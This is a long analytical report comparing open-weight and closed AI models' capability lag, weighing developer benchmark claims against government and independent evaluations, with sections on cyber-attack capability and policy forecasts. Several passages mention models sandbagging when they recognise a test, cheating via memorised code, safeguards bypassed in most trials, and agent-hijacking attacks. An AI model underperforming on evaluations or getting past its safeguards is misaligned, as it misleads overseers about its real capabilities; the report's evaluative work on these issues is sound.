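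CAISI did not convert K2 Thinking's results into months. On Epoch AI's index, K2 Thinking scored 146.1 points, a level that OpenAI's o3 had reached 6.7 months earlier. Its SMT score alone would have suggested that it had already caught up with GPT-5, which was then three months old.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In a passage that CAISI quotes, Z.ai calls it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with capability "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". Anthropic had released those models 61 and 19 days earlier, so the claim, which covers only coding, implies a lag of 0.6 to 2.0 months.

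CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, which gives a lag of 6.1 months. This doesn't refute Z.ai's claim, because a model can be two months behind in coding and six months behind overall. CAISI's software tests are a fairer check of that claim.

| Model | Release date | PortBench (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 60 | 79 |
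| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 43.8 | 73.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 41.7 | 75.3 |

CAISI accepted the first half of Z.ai's claim, that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes cyber tasks. It disputed the second half because GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. That difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the kind Z.ai was referring to. It scored four points below Opus 4.6 on the same test, but that difference could be due to chance.

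PortBench is good evidence that GLM-5.2 was behind, but it can't show by how many months. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 score almost the same on it, although Anthropic released them nearly four months apart, and GPT-5.5 beats both by more than 17 points. A model that scored just under 60% could be behind any of Anthropic's releases from February to May.

Z.ai also qualified its claim with the words "under similar token consumption". CAISI gave every model the same token limit, but the models could use different amounts within it. Opus 4.8 may have scored higher partly because it used more tokens. CAISI would have to compare the models' scores at similar token use to test Z.ai's claim.

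Two other indexes give overall lags for GLM-5.2 that differ by about a factor of two. GLM-5.2 scores 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and yaroslavvb's tracker matches that score to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores 152.0. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released 6.9 months before GLM-5.2, and the most recent record-holder that GLM-5.2 beat was GPT-5 Pro, released 8.3 months before it.

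#### Did the lag shrink between April and June?

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months and GLM-5.2 by about six. The difference may not reflect progress by open-weight models, because CAISI changed its tests between the two estimates. The 15 benchmarks behind its July estimate include ExploitBench, a hacking test, and leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

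CAISI ran eight tests on both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If the four remaining fields are weighted equally, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 16.6 points on those tests and GLM-5.2 trails it by 14.4. Most of the improvement comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored two points lower than V4 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

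Epoch's index even suggests that the lag of the best open-weight model grew. GLM-5.2 scored only one point higher than Kimi K2.6 had in April, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to beat either of them. GLM-5.2 came out eight weeks after Kimi K2.6, so its lag was 6.9 months instead of 5.0.

### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI estimates longer lags than the developers do, and it is a government body, so its estimates have considerable influence in policy debates. There are four main reasons to doubt them.

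#### A government with a stake

CAISI's position could lead it to favour tests on which American models do well, even without meaning to. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

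CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. In May 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven tests. In September 2025, by contrast, it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also reported that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking attacks, in which malicious text takes control of an AI agent, better than the other open-weight models it tested.

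CAISI's political position is a good reason to check its results. The strongest support for them comes from Epoch AI, which is not a government body and used different tests. Its index gives almost the same lag as CAISI for V4 Pro and a slightly longer one for GLM-5.2.

#### Unpublished tests

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, because CAISI built it and keeps it private. In May 2026, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description. The GLM-5.2 report, published two months later, describes the test in two sentences: the model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. Outsiders can't tell from this which languages and tools CAISI chose, or whether they suit some models better than others.

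Keeping the tasks private also makes PortBench useful, because developers can't train on them. Without PortBench, V4 Pro would still trail Opus 4.6 by 6.6 points instead of 7.7. ARC Prize, which is independent of the government, controls the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and CTF-Archive is public, so other testers can check CAISI's results on both.

PortBench matters more for GLM-5.2 because CAISI used it to dispute Z.ai's coding claim. Without it, the only software evidence in the table is SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers'. An independent review of PortBench would therefore help settle the coding dispute more than the overall dispute.

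#### A few tests carrying the result

Three tests carry half the weight in CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro and account for 17.8 of the 20 points by which the model trails GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated one of the three scores, the 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, from a subset of the tasks. The published margin of 28 points either way on CAISI's scale equals less than a month of progress at the pace that followed GPT-5's release. That margin doesn't include the larger uncertainty, which is how much the result would change with a different choice of tests. Epoch's interval for V4 Pro is more than five months wide.

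In CAISI's defence, the other six tests barely separate the models, so most of the information from any useful suite will come from the tests that are still hard.

CAISI had also committed to the suite before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it did not pick the three tests because V4 Pro failed them. The GLM-5.2 report includes no similar statement, and the suite had changed by then. CAISI's results would be easier to trust if it gave a reason for every test it adds or removes.

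Weighting the five fields equally is also just one of several sensible choices. A company choosing a model for scientific questions has little use for results on hacking challenges or abstract puzzles, and for its purposes V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6. A government worried about autonomous agents would give cyber and software even more weight than CAISI did.

#### Restricted token budgets

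CAISI's token limits on agentic tasks work against models that write at length, while attackers and paying customers can simply let a model continue.

The token limits apply only to PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. On the other six tests, again weighting each field equally, V4 Pro is still 4.6 points behind Opus 4.6, though only because of ARC-AGI-2. The limits are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could explain a good part of it in cyber and software. CAISI could resolve the question by publishing how often each model ran out of tokens, or by rerunning a sample of the failed tasks with twice as many tokens.

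Some limit is necessary for a fair comparison, and an equal one also counts against closed models that reason at length.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It wrote that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently outperformed the other models Moonshot tested, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was then 37 days old and Opus 4.8 was 49 days old. Moonshot gave no lag in months, but its ranking implies a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

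The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave the same ranking, with K3 third behind Fable 5 and Sol. From this, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.22 months to the first closed model above K3 and 1.61 months to the best one below it. In this case, independent testing confirmed the developer's claim almost exactly. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, K3 ranked second on the index of another testing firm, Vals AI.

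K3 got this result without using an unusually large amount of computing. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3 also used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 and scored higher.

Epoch's index gives a much longer lag. Before Epoch had published a score for K3, scaling01 estimated it at 158.3 points by converting K3's Artificial Analysis score to Epoch's scale. Fitting the first available benchmark results directly gave 155.5 points, which scaling01 used for the published lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Some of those benchmark results came from Moonshot, so the longer lag did not depend on excluding self-reported scores.

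By 1 September, Epoch AI had scored K3 at 157.3 points, closer to the converted estimate than to the direct one. The lag stayed the same because K3 was still between two closed models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Interpolating linearly between them gives a lag of 4.9 months.

| K3's score on Epoch's index | First closed model to match or beat it | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 154.7 (bottom of the 90% interval) | GPT-5.2 Pro | 7.1 |
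| 157.3 (central estimate) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |
| 159.7 (top of the 90% interval) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2.8 |

Even at the top of Epoch's interval, the lag is longer than on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 attributes the difference to what the indexes measure. Agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for general capability.

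That distinction is reasonable, but which index is more useful depends on the question. The Artificial Analysis result is more useful for deciding whether to replace a closed coding agent with K3, and Epoch's index is more useful for questions about research-level mathematics, where K3 did poorly.

Using trend lines fitted to many releases, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models lag by 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on Epoch's. K3's lag was shorter than both, so K3 was either a lucky outlier or the start of a faster trend. Lambert was more optimistic, writing in Interconnects that K3's release had cut the gap from the usual estimate of six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

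These lags are measured to the day K3 was announced. Its weights were still unpublished a week later, so the lag for a downloadable model was at least 0.2 months longer on every scale.

CAISI has not provided an overall figure. Its July assessment with UK AISI covers only cyber capability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got a slightly higher score from an independent evaluation than from Moonshot's own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (23 October 2026) describes the model as K3 with much more training after its initial learning from text. It reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

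Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench itself and got 67%, according to the Chinese media account 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was the highest score it had recorded on the benchmark. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the figure as 67.2%, 1.5 points above Moonshot's own. The two runs may have used different harnesses, but there is no sign that Moonshot inflated its score.

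字母榜 reports that K3.1 Pro placed third with 1,846 points on GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional tasks. Opus 5.5 led with 1,866. On an ordinary Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons.

Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a score of 55 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which would put K3.1 Pro second. Artificial Analysis's own page ranks K3.1 Pro fourth, perhaps because the page counts different settings of one model separately. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot published them on 4 November.

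This near parity disappeared in the next version of the index, which put K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the best closed model. On 4 December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagships, EconoTimes gave K3.1 Pro a score of about 46 to 47, roughly 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. EconoTimes did not say when it collected those figures, so they may not fully reflect the November releases.

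The new flagships could widen the gap in points but could not change the backward-looking lag. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to count that lag as 52 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and 64 days when it released the weights.

EconoTimes misreads this measurement when it claims in its headline that K3.1 Pro reached an American model's level "within 93 days". Those 93 days include the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights.

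### Corrected scores or different tests?

V4 Pro's lag is about six months longer on CAISI's tests than on DeepSeek's. Five extra points on all nine of CAISI's tests are worth about two months on its scale, so inflated scores would have to be overstated by about 15 points on every test to explain the difference. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, and V4 Pro's 96% in mathematics leaves no room for an overstatement that large. In CAISI's runs on the six tests other than PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro was within a point of Opus 4.6. Almost all of the shift therefore comes from the added tests and the conditions under which CAISI ran them.

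Kimi K3's lag can come out longer without any correction to its scores. Moonshot's ranking and the Artificial Analysis index both give a lag of just over one month, while Epoch's index gives 4.4 months by the same rule. The difference of about three months is therefore between two independent organisations, Artificial Analysis and Epoch. K3.1 Pro's only directly comparable score went up when someone else ran the test.

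The difference between GLM-5.2's claimed lag of under two months and its measured lag of six is harder to break down by cause. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, so those scores did not contribute. Part of the difference arises because the claim was about coding and the measurement covered overall capability. But GLM-5.2 also did clearly worse than Opus 4.8 on both of CAISI's coding tests, one of them public. Inflated scores, a harness that suits Z.ai's model or CAISI's token budget could each explain that result. Rerunning Z.ai's coding tests with its own harness and with a standard one would show which explanation is right.

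The lags on Epoch's index in the table use the index's scores as of 1 September 2026. For ranges, the lower figure counts from the first closed model to match or beat the open-weight model, and the higher figure counts from the last record-holder that the open-weight model beat.

| Release | Lag claimed or implied by the developer (months) | Artificial Analysis scales (months) | Epoch AI's index (months) | CAISI, overall (months) |
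|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | About 2 from its scores, as CAISI reads them; 3 to 6 in its report | No figure | 8.5 to 10.4 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | 0.6 to 2.0, coding only | 3.4 (yaroslavvb) | 6.9 to 8.3 | About 6 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.6 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 | Cyber result only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | Matches or approaches the best closed models; no months given | 1.7 at launch, 2.1 when the weights came out (Raschka) | Released after the September data | No figure |

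## Lag in cyber capability, where developers publish few scores

In mid-2026, developers provided few scores to verify for cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software and networks. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's launch table for Kimi K3 had none. Estimates of the lag therefore come from government institutes and a few outside testers, who mostly put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones at release. A model's cyber lag can be shorter or longer than its overall lag.

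### UK AISI's short tasks and simulated network

In its July 2026 study, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, each covering a specific skill. It rated 18 as suitable for people with technical training but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

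V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. But each expert task is worth 12.5 points of the expert-level score, so the test could easily miss a difference on the hardest tasks.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

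UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the planning problem without changing the weights.

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It used 70 of its 96 tasks in the new study to compare results over time. But the 2025 results were internal, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement depends on which models it tested.

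Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out large differences in price. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If failures are partly bad luck, a comparison at equal cost would show a shorter lag than one at equal token use.

### CAISI's result and the joint test of Kimi K3

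CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. It mainly used CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. UK AISI also found these two models similar using its own tasks, so the four-month figure probably doesn't depend on one unusual test. The match is only approximate. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, while Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in CAISI's earlier evaluation, though chance could explain the difference.

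A week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment does not explain the change. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

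The two institutes did not convert K3's results into months, but CAISI's results imply a lag of at least 2.8 months on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5, released 2.8 months before K3, scored 40.7% on that test in CAISI's runs. The most capable models also reached the most serious level of exploit on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Measured by first completion, K3 lagged by about three months. But the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten runs, so K3 had not matched their reliability.

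One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. First completion may therefore be the better measure of danger where attackers can easily retry and failures go unnoticed. Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route in that its designers built on purpose.

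### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai did publish cyber scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If Z.ai had published only the CyberGym score, its model would have appeared level with the frontier.

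Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 may not be comparable with CAISI's scores, because CAISI wrote its own implementation of the test. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3, but that difference may misstate the gap between the two models.

Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

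Some of this skill may come from remembering code seen in training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also had the model look for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

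In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capability. It used a version of its capability index built from cyber tests, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Epoch cautioned that some scores come from only a few tests.

This estimate looks longer than UK AISI's four to seven months mainly because Epoch measured the lag up to October, while UK AISI measured it up to each model's release. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 3.7 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and 5.8 months before Epoch published its estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, so the lag for the downloadable model is about 4.2 months.

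UK AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 came within two points of GPT-5.5 about four months later.

### Why a general lag can't stand in for a cyber lag

The table compares overall and cyber lags at each model's announcement.

| Model | Overall lag (months) | Cyber lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 (CAISI) | About 4 (CAISI and UK AISI's short tasks); almost 7 (simulated network) |
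| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 (CAISI) | 5 (UK AISI's short tasks); about 7 or more (simulated network) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 (Artificial Analysis); 4.4 to 5.3 (Epoch AI) | At least 2.8 (ExploitBench); about 3 to first completion (simulated network) |

CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's lag is about two months shorter for cyber capability than overall. A defender who relied on the overall figure would have expected about two more months to prepare than CAISI's cyber tests indicated. For K3, an overall score could instead understate the cyber lag. K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index but scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8.

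An overall index can hide a large change in one field, such as a model's ability to attack networks. Cyber had a fifth of the weight in CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, so a model that gained 20 points in cyber and nothing elsewhere would gain only four points overall, or about 1.6 months on CAISI's scale.

No fixed correction converts a general lag into a cyber lag. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cyber (six to seven months) than in general capability (four months), while CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber for GLM-5.2. But Epoch's general figure dates from May and uses a more lenient rule for when a model has caught up, so the two Epoch figures don't show that open-weight models are weaker at cyber than at other tasks. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. Estimating the lag in biology, for example, requires separate tests.

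### When a developer gains from a low score

Developers normally benefit from high scores, but a high score for a dangerous skill can invite criticism or regulation. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits. According to Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed* (2026), this ability had grown as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced it to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

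Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws, allowing three attempts per task. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Equivalent number out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
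| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 | 19 |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. If so, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks with the data removed. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. Moonshot's figures therefore give little evidence that the removal worked, though the rise from 7 tasks to 17 since K3 is too large to attribute to chance.

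Even if the scores are taken at face value, the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also did little to limit open-weight models as a group, because V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro does not extend the frontier of cyber capability because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By this argument, a longer lag makes the release look more responsible. A developer in that position could test its model with a weak harness, a small token budget or few attempts and accurately report the resulting score. In the formula for the gap, b<sub>O</sub> would be negative, so the gap would look larger than it is and defenders would think they had more time than they do.

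There is no sign that Moonshot did this, and a developer trying to hide a dangerous skill would be unlikely to publish a score of 81%. Closed developers have interests too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells competing models and benefits if customers and governments see open-weight ones as dangerous.

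### What an independent check would need to show

An independent tester would first have to establish that K3.1 Pro is weaker than it would otherwise have been. This requires a much larger test and access to the version trained without the removal, which Moonshot has not said it will share. To detect a drop from 90.5% to 81% four times out of five, a tester would need roughly 200 tasks per version, or fewer if it compared the two versions task by task. The tasks should involve software that was not in the training data, so that neither version can solve them from memory.

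The tester would also have to check whether a low score reflects a lack of skill. A model that refuses a task, or that does less than its best when it recognises a test, gets the same low score as one that can't do the task. Removing the model's refusals and testing it with the strongest available harness and a generous token budget would help.

It is harder to tell how much further training would restore the skill. K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability, and anyone who downloads it can train it on security material again. Training is expensive because the model has nearly three trillion parameters, so this is probably a bigger concern with well-funded groups than with lone criminals. A tester could train copies of the released model at several levels of spending and record how quickly the score recovers. If a few thousand dollars of training brought it back to 90%, the removal would give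 defenders very little extra time.

To check Moonshot's claim about the lag, the tester would then compare both the released and the retrained model with named closed models that had been public for three months, with those closed models' safeguards off. The retrained model's results matter more, because attackers can make the same changes. The tester would have to keep the retrained weights and the training data private, since publishing them would give attackers the skill that Moonshot tried to remove.

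## How verified scores change forecasts used in policy

Replacing a developer's claims with independent results can move a policy forecast by half a year. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models trail by two months, as DeepSeek's scores imply, they should have matched it in June. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag moves that date to December. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. How a forecaster uses the lag can shift the date by several more months.

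### Where the figures came from

Few of the lags between frontier and open-weight models quoted in policy debates came directly from developers' scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a lag of four to eight months. Most of the report's findings come from the institute's own tests, but the institute attributes this range to "external data". It also tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

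Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7% on public leaderboards. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores on those leaderboards were rising, so a small percentage does not necessarily mean near parity.

The debate changed in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the lead gone. It said American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and gave CAISI's eight months as a recent example. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks".

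Axios relied mainly on Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. These results are independent of Moonshot, so checking the company's own scores would not have changed the story. Moonshot was more cautious in its announcement than Axios was.

Other tests gave different results. When Moonshot published the weights, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that K3 was far behind the frontier in cyber capability and mathematics. K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*, so by that measure K3 was about as good as people should have expected.

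### How officials use the lag

The clearest official use of such estimates is in cyber defence. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months and concluded that defenders "have a short window to prepare". Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes this passage in *Import AI 465*. He argues that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to powerful models, so the gap will determine much of the policy discussion. His company sells closed models and would benefit from rules that favour them, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

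An estimate of the lag between open and frontier models can still be cited after the models it describes are out of date. On 9 August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the most capable open models were four to seven months behind the frontier. That range described GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by then Moonshot had released K3, which had done better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tests.

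The lag also matters in arguments about export controls on chips. A short lag could suggest that the controls have failed, but Axios mentions that Chinese developers may also have kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies may also have been holding back their best models. A verified benchmark score can't show whether a government needs better enforcement to stop smuggling or limits on access to American models to prevent distillation.

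### When will open weights match Claude Mythos Preview?

A forecaster must first estimate a score for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not release the model to the public and published results only on its own version of the ECI. scaling01 converted these results to about 161 points on Epoch's scale, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Two other estimates were 161 and 161.5. These estimates are plausible because Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, has an official score of 160.

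The forecast's target therefore depends on a closed developer's own figures. At 14 points a year, each point of error in Mythos Preview's score moves the forecast date by almost a month, and the eight-point interval covers about seven months.

#### Why adding the lag is an error

The simplest forecast adds a measured lag to 7 April 2026. A lag of two months gives June, four months gives August and eight months gives December. In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests, which gives December 2026 to February 2027.

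These forecasts have a basic flaw because a backward-looking lag contains no information about the new model. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with an ECI score of 151.0 and a lag of five months. That lag would have been the same whether Mythos Preview had scored 158 or 180, even though open-weight developers would need longer to reach 180.

A better estimate uses the distance that remains:

waiting time = (target score − best open-weight score) / pace of open-weight models

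K2.6 scored 10 ECI points below Mythos Preview. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's models were gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, they would close the gap in 8.7 months, in January 2027. Adding K2.6's five-month lag to 7 April instead gives September 2026. The two forecasts use the same scores but differ by four months.

Adding the lag works if open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones at a constant delay. Here, they would have had to gain 10 points between 20 April and early September, a pace of 26 points a year. Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developer in scaling01's estimates, was gaining 16.2 points a year. Moonshot did gain about 26 points a year between K2.6 and K3, but K3 was still almost four points below Mythos Preview.

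The delay has not been constant either. Epoch AI found that Chinese models' lag had varied between four and 14 months since 2023. It also found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to focus on reasoning models. A lag measured before such a change reflects how quickly other developers copied the older, slower improvements.

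#### The trend-line forecasts

scaling01 extended trend lines for Chinese models until they reached 161, rather than adding a lag. The line for all leading Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027 (90% range 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027), 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The separate lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026.

The 90% range is too narrow because it treats Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161. If the true score were 166, the date would be about another four months later at Moonshot's pace.

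The forecasts also used K3's preliminary score, which was 1.8 points below the one Epoch AI later published. At Moonshot's pace, that difference equals about a month and a half of progress, though a trend line fitted to many releases would shift less. In this case, the later score, which was based on more complete testing, made the forecast date earlier.

#### What had happened by December

Only an ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, would settle whether open-weight models had reached an ECI score of 161. Without one, the best substitute is the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka used. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on that index, above Claude Fable 5 and on par with Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 is about as capable as Mythos Preview, open-weight models reached that level by 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. That was 6.9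 months after Anthropic's announcement.

| Method | Forecast date | Compared with 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 months (DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI reads them) | 7 June 2026 | 5 months too early |
| Add 4 months (Epoch AI's average for early 2026) | 7 August 2026 | 3 months too early |
| Add 8 months (CAISI's tests of V4 Pro) | 7 December 2026 | 1 month too late |
| Moonshot's trend line (scaling01) | 23 December 2026 | 1.6 months too late |
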